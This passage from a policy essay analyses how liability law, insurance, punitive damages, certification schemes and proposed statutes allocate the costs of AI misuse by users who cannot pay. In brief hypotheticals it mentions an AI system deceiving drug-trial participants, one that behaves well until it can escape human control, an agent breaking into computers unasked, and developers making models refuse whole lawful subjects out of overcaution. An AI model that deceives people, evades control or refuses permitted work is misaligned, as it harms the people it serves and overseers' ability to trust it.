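A minimum-assets rule avoids this loss of care because the company still risks its own money. But Shavell found that the best minimum is always below the possible harm. A minimum of $10 trillion would close every AI company. A minimum of $100 billion would leave only a few very large companies, and it would not make them more careful because it only restricts who may take part. But it would keep out the companies with the least to lose, and a legislature could apply it only to companies whose models have dangerous capabilities.

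Insurance can add little to the largest developers' incentive to take precautions, because not enough cover is available. Suppose that the developer with $1 trillion must buy $20 billion of cover from an insurer that can observe its precautions and charges a premium equal to the expected payout. Halving the 1-in-1,000 risk would cut its premium by only $10 million. For a start-up with $1 billion in assets, the same policy would raise the value of the precaution under strict liability from $500,000 to about $10.5 million. That is still far less than $800 million, but it would justify many cheaper measures.

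### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. Trout's 2025 paper lists what insurers can do: charge careful customers less, make customers pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse cover, fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. But competing insurers may not do these things. If one funds research, its rivals benefit too, and if it demands expensive precautions, customers may move to a less demanding insurer. Many insurers of bars in South Carolina likewise demanded few precautions.

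Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, preferably one owned by its customers (a mutual). It would cover only catastrophes, and the law would require developers to join. A single insurer would keep the full benefit of any research it paid for, and developers could not escape its demands by switching insurers. Trout would also forbid a developer to meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the policy would still be backed only by the developer's own money.

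Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. The proposal is consistent with experience in the nuclear industry, but nuclear engineers could study a fairly stable design for decades. An AI insurer would have to price coverage for models that change every few months, and it could easily charge too little for a danger that had not yet caused any losses. A mutual run by a few rival developers might also be lenient with all of them.

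### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have mostly moved toward excluding harm by AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared clauses in 2025 that exclude harm by generative AI from general liability policies. Trout notes that ordinary policies already exclude many catastrophes, including warlike acts, nuclear accidents and the failure of critical infrastructure.

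*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers, and could not afford a single mistake by one that caused many losses at once. Insurers can usually rely on most customers having no accident in a given year, but a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of them on the same day.

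In August 2026, insurers were preparing to use AI exclusions, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help build an AI insurance market.

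Exclusions may be hard to apply when a criminal is involved because, as EconoFact points out, it can be difficult to prove whether an attacker used AI to write or deliver malicious software. EconoFact also notes that some insurers have begun to sell policies designed for AI. One start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent that a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). Such an insurer could see its customers' precautions, as Shavell's model requires, but $10 million would cover little of the harm from a catastrophe.

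Anthropic told investors in October that its insurance might be inadequate. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company warned in its filing that there might be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. After a disaster, those parties could compete with victims for the same money.

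Large developers do not necessarily become less careful when insurers exclude AI harm from their policies. A company that must pay for a $5 billion loss itself has more reason to prevent it than one whose insurer would pay without having checked its precautions. The exclusions are a bigger problem when a small business uses AI carelessly, because without insurance it is much more likely to be unable to pay damages.

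### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes modest harm that could easily have been a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for that risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company can pay for these injuries, but they show that the system deceives people, and such a system might do something much worse.

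In the example with $10 trillion of harm, the developer could pay only $1 trillion. At a 1-in-1,000 risk, the unpaid $9 trillion amounts to $9 billion of expected harm. Punitive damages could cover that amount if near misses were common enough.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed each time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | $90 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | $900 billion |
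| 5 | 1 in 200 | $1.8 trillion |

If there were 100 near misses for each catastrophe, the developer could pay the damages needed. If the $800 million precaution also halved the number of near misses, it would save the developer $5 billion under strict liability, as much as it saves society. If there were only five near misses for each catastrophe, the damages needed would exceed everything the developer owns. Weil accepts this limit and says a system of government approval may be needed if near misses turn out to be rare.

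Smaller harms that give warning of the worst dangers may well be rare. Weil himself describes an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Crimes by users might give more warning, because clumsy attackers are probably more common than skilled ones. But if the police stop a man before he releases a poison, nobody has an injury to sue over, however much a chatbot helped him.

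The courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages, which they normally reserve for especially bad conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A court could therefore usually award $90 billion only if the actual harm were at least about $10 billion, which is too large to count as a near miss.

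A court would also have to estimate how likely a disaster had been. If it ignored precautions that made a near miss less likely to turn into a catastrophe, developers would have no reason to take them. And a developer that might have to pay billions for a small accident would have a strong reason to settle quietly or hide what went wrong.

### How companies put their assets out of reach

So far we have assumed that the developer's assets are fixed, but a company can arrange to have fewer assets that victims can claim. Che and Spier describe how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. A permit to run a taxi was worth about $275,000, but owners borrowed so heavily against their permits that accident victims could collect little. Owners of large fleets also divided them into many small companies with two or three taxis each. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf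 Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before tankers carried it to American refineries.

Borrowing protects assets from accident victims because a secured lender, who has a claim on specific property, collects first. Che and Spier imagine an owner who has a permit worth $300 and will earn another $200. An accident would cost $1,000, and he could cut its probability from 20% to 10% by spending $18 on care. If he borrows $300 against the permit, he still has $200 to lose, so he takes care because it cuts his expected loss by $20, more than it costs. If he borrows $500 against the permit and his earnings, and spends or hides the extra $200, he has nothing to lose and takes no care.

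Paying victims before lenders would stop the owner from borrowing too much, but lenders would then charge more interest because they might lose their money. That would leave the owner with about $167 to lose, so care would save him only $16.70, and he would skip it. Che and Spier therefore suggest paying lenders first up to a fixed limit, here the $300 he needs for the permit, and paying victims before any further loans are repaid.

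If an AI developer borrows against its data centres or rents them, victims can collect less from it. They cannot seize computers that belong to someone else, and Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments includes leases. Companies have ordinary reasons to borrow and rent, so these arrangements do not prove that a developer is trying to avoid liability.

A developer could also put its most dangerous model into a subsidiary with little money. Courts seldom make a parent company pay merely because its subsidiary is poor. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York court refused to make a man who had divided his taxis among small companies pay personally when one of the taxis injured someone. Victims could still sue the parent for its own carelessness if its staff had trained the model or chosen its safeguards.

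Shedding assets can defeat a negligence rule as well as strict liability. If the developer with $1 trillion put $300 billion out of reach, it would have only $700 billion to lose and would no longer pay for the $800 million precaution. Still, a developer that intends to take due care has less reason to shed assets under negligence, because it does not expect to owe anything. A minimum-assets rule could make shedding harder, provided it counted only what the company would have left after paying its secured lenders.

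## Laws and proposals that divide liability between user and developer

Suppose a penniless user carries out an attack that does $1 million of harm, and a jury assigns 80% of the fault to him and 20% to a solvent developer that carelessly failed to stop him. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the whole $1 million. Under several-only liability, where each defendant owes only its own share, the developer pays $200,000 and the victim bears the other $800,000.

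### Who pays the user's share

Many American states use a rule between these two. Some make a defendant liable for the whole award only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, such as 51%. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for other losses, such as pain and grief. In the table, $400,000 of the harm is assumed to be economic.

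| Rule | Developer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several for economic losses only | $520,000 | $480,000 |
| Joint and several from 51% of the fault | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Several only | $200,000 | $800,000 |

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) list several states that divide an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. If the jury had assigned 70% of the fault to the user, 20% to the developer and 10% to the victim, the developer would take on two-thirds of the user's $700,000 and the victim one-third. The developer would pay about $667,000 in total.

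These rules affect deterrence as well as compensation. Suppose the attack has a 2% chance of happening, and a $5,000 safeguard would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $10,000. Under joint and several liability, a careless developer expects to pay $20,000, so it buys the safeguard to avoid being at fault. Under several-only liability, it expects to pay only $4,000, less than the safeguard costs, so it doesn't buy it.

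Several-only liability deters developers least when the user is malicious, because a jury will usually blame a criminal much more than a careless company. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury put 75% of the fault on a man who attacked a bar's customer, 20% on the bar and 5% on the customer. The appeals court held that the bar owed only 20% of the customer's noneconomic losses. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a company that carelessly fails to protect someone from a specific risk of crime should also be liable for the criminal's share.

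Joint and several liability can be too harsh, as it was for South Carolina bars that were 1% at fault. It also makes a mistaken finding of fault more expensive for developers, which gives them another reason to refuse harmless requests.

Interest groups disagree on this choice. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), recommends several-only liability. The firm invests in AI companies and would benefit if they paid less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has written a model bill for state legislatures that would authorise joint and several liability among the parties in a frontier model's value chain.

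### Do jurors change their findings?

If a rich company that is 1% at fault is liable for all the damages, sympathetic jurors might find it 1% at fault just to get the victim paid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors. Each participant judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system itself.

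About 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Often they had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 answers the victim or user received more than a proportional share.

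For example, one participant at first blamed the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the system 15%. When the system could no longer be blamed, the participant blamed the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. If the harm was $1 million and the user had no money, the company would pay $300,000 under several-only liability with the second division. It would have paid $550,000 if the system's 15% had been added to its original 40%. Ramakrishnan cites a California law that forbids defendants to escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The experiment suggests that some jurors may blame the system even without hearing that argument.

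In the last stage, a third of the participants learned rules under which every party bears only its own share. The others learned a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability. Participants then divided the fault again, while a calculator showed them how much each party would pay. Of the 258 answers under a threshold rule, 10 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Taking all the rules together, the researchers estimated that a threshold made a finding in the victim's favour 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect by itself.

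Under joint and several liability, participants could easily help the victim by assigning the company any fault at all, which would have made it liable for the user's share. In 58 of the 68 answers in that group, the participant had previously found the company blameless. Only two of those 58 changed, both to 10%. Under a different rule, one participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the threshold at which it would have to pay everything. The participant justified this by assuming that the company had given a false assurance, which the case description did not mention.

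Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault. Their experiment supports this for accidents, but its participants decided alone and did not know who could pay. A real jury may have to choose between a large AI company and a dead teenager's estate, and would then be more tempted to find the company slightly at fault. The experiment also did not test whether the rule would make companies more careful or lead them to make their AI refuse too many requests.

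In May 2026, Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act with a law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and divides liability this way only in discrimination suits over important decisions that automated systems materially influence. The deployer in such a case is usually a business that the victim can identify and sue. If the deployer is insolvent, the victim will probably bear its share of the loss, because Colorado generally makes each defendant pay only for its own fault.

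### Immunity on the gun industry's model

Congress gave gun companies much stronger protection in the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. The act bars most lawsuits against manufacturers and sellers over crimes others commit with their guns. A victim can still sue a shop that supplied a gun to someone it knew, or should have known, was likely to hurt somebody. A victim can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation caused the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

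In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court interpreted the exception narrowly. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers, arguing that they aided and abetted illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for drug cartels. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. Following *Taamneh*, it reasoned that aiding and abetting requires more than failing to stop some customers from misusing ordinary goods.

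No federal law gives AI developers similar immunity. If Congress passed one, the victim of a penniless criminal would usually receive nothing from the developer, even if a cheap safeguard would have prevented the crime. The 2005 act allows some claims over defective guns, but it treats a shooter's deliberate crime as the only cause of the harm. The threat of such claims therefore gives a manufacturer no reason to add a lock that stops a thief from firing the gun. An AI law with the same clause would leave developers liable for some accidents but remove the incentive to guard against malicious users.

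Immunity is also harder to justify for a hosted model than for a gun, because the developer can still refuse a user's next request. The exception for shops that supply dangerous people could cover a developer that keeps serving a user after its staff have seen that user planning an attack. The developer could avoid this liability by not monitoring what users do, unless courts enforced the words "should have known".

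### Safe harbours for certified developers

A legislature could instead protect developers from liability only if they meet certain standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join. If a private body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could not sue the developer in tort over misuse by its customers. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

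Ball wants several private bodies to compete, because he doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with AI. These bodies would examine the whole company rather than each model, since developers update models almost weekly. Their standards might cover user monitoring, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and government testing before release. Ball acknowledges that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor use, and leaves open how his system should treat them.

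Certification could deter carelessness better than lawsuits if the certifier inspects safeguards that a court would never see. But a certified developer is not liable for misuse, so liability gives it no reason to do more than the certificate requires. The Texas safe harbour for bars that send their staff on approved courses has the same drawback.

The certifier also has to be strict. Suppose a careless developer expects to pay $5 million a year in damages for misuse. A strict certifier charges $500,000 and requires safeguards that cost $3 million, while a lenient one charges $1 million and requires none. The developer will choose the lenient certifier, which costs it $2.5 million less, and the harm will continue. Ball includes measures against such a race to the bottom, so his plan depends on the government noticing lenient certifiers and revoking their licences before serious harm occurs.

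In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. He would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a risk.

California considered a version of the safe harbour. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill originally gave civil immunity for harm by an AI model if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified the model. As described, this immunity is broader than Ball's proposal because it isn't limited to misuse.

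The bill changed considerably before it became law on September 9, 2026, the date given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The 2026 version described in the California Assembly's *SB 813* concerns "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that a state agency recognises as experts. They check whether an AI system complies with state law or meets an advanced safety standard. A state can recognise auditors without giving immunity to the developers they approve, so recognising them does not in itself establish Ball's safe harbour.

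### Who checks the certifiers?

*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) examines how to keep such certifiers honest. Its gatekeepers are the auditors and certifiers of AI systems, whereas the gatekeepers in most of the cases so far have been companies that serve the wrongdoer. Langenbucher argues against making certifiers strictly liable for their mistakes. Unlike accountants, who apply settled rules, AI auditors have to interpret vague laws and disputed ideas such as fairness. They often see only part of a system, so they may be poorly placed to prevent the harm. Strict liability could also make them demand more precautions than are worthwhile.

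She recommends that a public authority accredit certifiers and require them to be independent of their clients. Certifiers would publish their testing methods and a short certificate or score for each system. Companies would set up committees with expertise in both AI and law to deal with certifiers. These rules would make lenient certifiers easier to spot, which matters because new firms have little reputation to lose and large accounting firms may sell consulting to the companies they audit.

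A scandal over breast implants showed the need for such rules. The French manufacturer PIP filled its implants with industrial silicone, although TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved its quality controls. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine a manufacturer's business records, and left national law to determine their liability to victims. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent. EU rules now require surprise inspections.

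Langenbucher's argument is persuasive for a certifier with limited access and modest fees. It does not justify exempting developers from liability, because they have full access to their models and control the safeguards. If a law protected both the developer and the certifier, the victim of an insolvent user would have nobody else to sue.

### Protection in return for disclosure

VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a federal bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would shield developers who disclose how they trained their models and what the models are designed to do. Congress has not passed it. The bill mainly concerns professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI to serve clients and would remain responsible for their own mistakes. These professionals usually have insurance, so the bill would harm victims much less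 than the same shield would if it covered crimes by anonymous users.

a16z notes that some proposals would limit the liability of developers who publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The text of SB 3444, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, shows what such a protocol might contain. Developers of frontier models would explain how they decide whether a model poses a critical risk, what they do to reduce foreseeable harm, and how they judge whether those measures work. Publication helps outsiders to criticise a weak plan. But if publishing is enough to earn protection, a developer can get it without making its model any safer.

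### Bills that would add to developers' liability

The best-known attempt to increase developers' responsibility, California's SB 1047, failed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes that their models caused or materially enabled, including through misuse. The bill covered harms such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law, but victims would still have had to rely on ordinary tort law.

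Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether people used a model in risky settings. In 2025 California passed a narrower law that, as Ramakrishnan notes, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, one of several drafts for Congress to consider. This discussion draft would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. A user's crime can be foreseeable, so the duty could extend to misuse.

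The SAFE AI Act is also only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers without being asked. The draft may not apply if a criminal asked for the break-in, because the user intended it, though a court might still call the action unintended if the developer had trained the agent to refuse. The draft would not override stronger state laws, so victims of misuse could still sue for negligence where their state allows it.

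The Future of Life Institute's model bill treats a frontier developer as the manufacturer of a product. Whether an AI model is defective would depend partly on its control mechanisms, safety protocols and pre-release tests. A developer would no longer count as the manufacturer if somebody else had substantially altered the model. This would protect many open-weight developers when criminals retrain their models, even if the developer could easily have foreseen the retraining.

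### The European Union's directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into their own laws. Langenbucher explains that it counts software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Victims can claim for death, injury and damage to property, including lost data. They have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where the evidence is hard to obtain.

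If several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. It also does not reduce a manufacturer's liability just because someone else contributed to the harm. If 80% of the fault lay with a user who could not pay and the rest with a defective AI system, the manufacturer would still owe the victim full compensation.

This is generous to victims once they prove a defect, but proving one will be hard when the user is a criminal. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how its users can reasonably be expected to behave. The directive's introduction says this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration. Carelessness fits that description much better than extortion. A court may still find a chatbot defective if it helps with an obvious crime, since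 people may be entitled to expect it to refuse.

The directive also leaves out many likely victims. Businesses cannot claim, and neither can a father who loses only money to a swindler using a cloned voice. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The EU had planned a separate directive on claims that require proof of fault, but Langenbucher reports that the Commission withdrew it in October 2025, so national law still governs those claims. The EU enforces its ban on nudification tools with fines, which don't compensate victims.

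The table compares the main designs when the user commits a crime and cannot pay.

| Design | What makes the developer liable | What protects it | Who bears the user's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-industry immunity | Knowingly breaking a sales or marketing law, and a few other exceptions | The user's crime | Usually the victim |
| Ball's safe harbour | Ordinary tort law, if it is not certified | Certification by a private body | The victim, if the developer is certified |
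| a16z's principles | Clear responsibility for the wrong | A presumption that the user is liable | The victim |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Carelessness about a catastrophe | Reasonable care | Depends on ordinary tort law |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model's unintended actions | Possibly, that the user intended the harm | Depends on state law |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | A defective model | Substantial alteration by someone else | The developer or another liable company |
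| EU directive | A defective product | Non-commercial open-source release, among other defences | The manufacturer, if a defect contributed |

### General-purpose tools and small firms

a16z argues that the person who uses AI to break the law should normally be liable. Courts would presume this unless responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for instance because it had designed the product for wrongdoing. a16z accepts that developers are better placed than users to change a model. But it expects many of the changes to be too broad. A developer that wanted to reduce the risk almost to zero might refuse whole subjects or give only generic answers. This is the problem of defensive overcaution, and the worry is reasonable for a model with thousands of lawful uses.

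The firm's other main concern is that liability would protect large companies from competition. A start-up might have to close over a $2 million legal bill even if it won the case, while a large developer could easily pay it. a16z therefore also wants caps on damages and ways to dismiss weak claims early. It says its funds last for 10 to 20 years, which gives it an interest in public trust as well as in low costs for the companies it owns.

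Ramakrishnan also supports early dismissal, but a16z's presumption goes further because it could protect a developer that had carelessly left out a cheap and accurate filter. The a16z proposals would also help the largest developers as much as the smallest. A legislature could limit the protection to small firms, but those firms are the least able to pay for serious harm, and a large company might put its riskiest model in a small subsidiary to qualify.

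a16z promises that people harmed by AI will have recourse against the perpetrator. That is worth little if the perpetrator is dead, anonymous or penniless. In the example with $1 million of harm, the victim would receive nothing if the presumption held, and at most $200,000 if the developer lost.

### Victims who signed no contract

Ball has also argued that contracts should play a larger role. In an essay on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he imagines AI systems negotiating terms between a developer and each business customer. A florist might get generous protection against losses, and a hospital less. Participating developers would be shielded from tort claims. Ball says the contracts could also provide for bystanders but would probably not cover catastrophes.

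In a comment on Hyperdimensional, a reader named Cullen argued that a careless developer and an innocent bystander cannot divide a loss by contract, so the law has to decide which of them bears it. He thought the developer should, because it could have made its product safer and the bystander could not. Another reader added that developers should not entirely escape liability for misuse when the user is judgment-proof. According to an article in Lawfare, companies owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, including people who are not their customers. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

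Ball answered that safety advocates focus too much on bystanders, and that contracts can help with some harm to them. A developer and a hospital might well agree to compensate injured patients, since both have reputations to protect, but an extortionist will not pay for a clause that compensates his victims. Ball also cited research that casts doubt on whether tort liability makes companies more careful, though evidence from Texas bars and American lenders suggests that it sometimes does.

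His later plan for certification answers part of the objection, because the safety standards would protect bystanders too. But they would still get no compensation from a certified developer when the user cannot pay. A legislature could fill that gap by requiring certified developers to contribute to a fund for victims. The federal vaccine programme, which a16z cites as a model for limiting liability, has such a fund. A tax on each dose pays for it, and people with a recognised injury can claim without proving fault.
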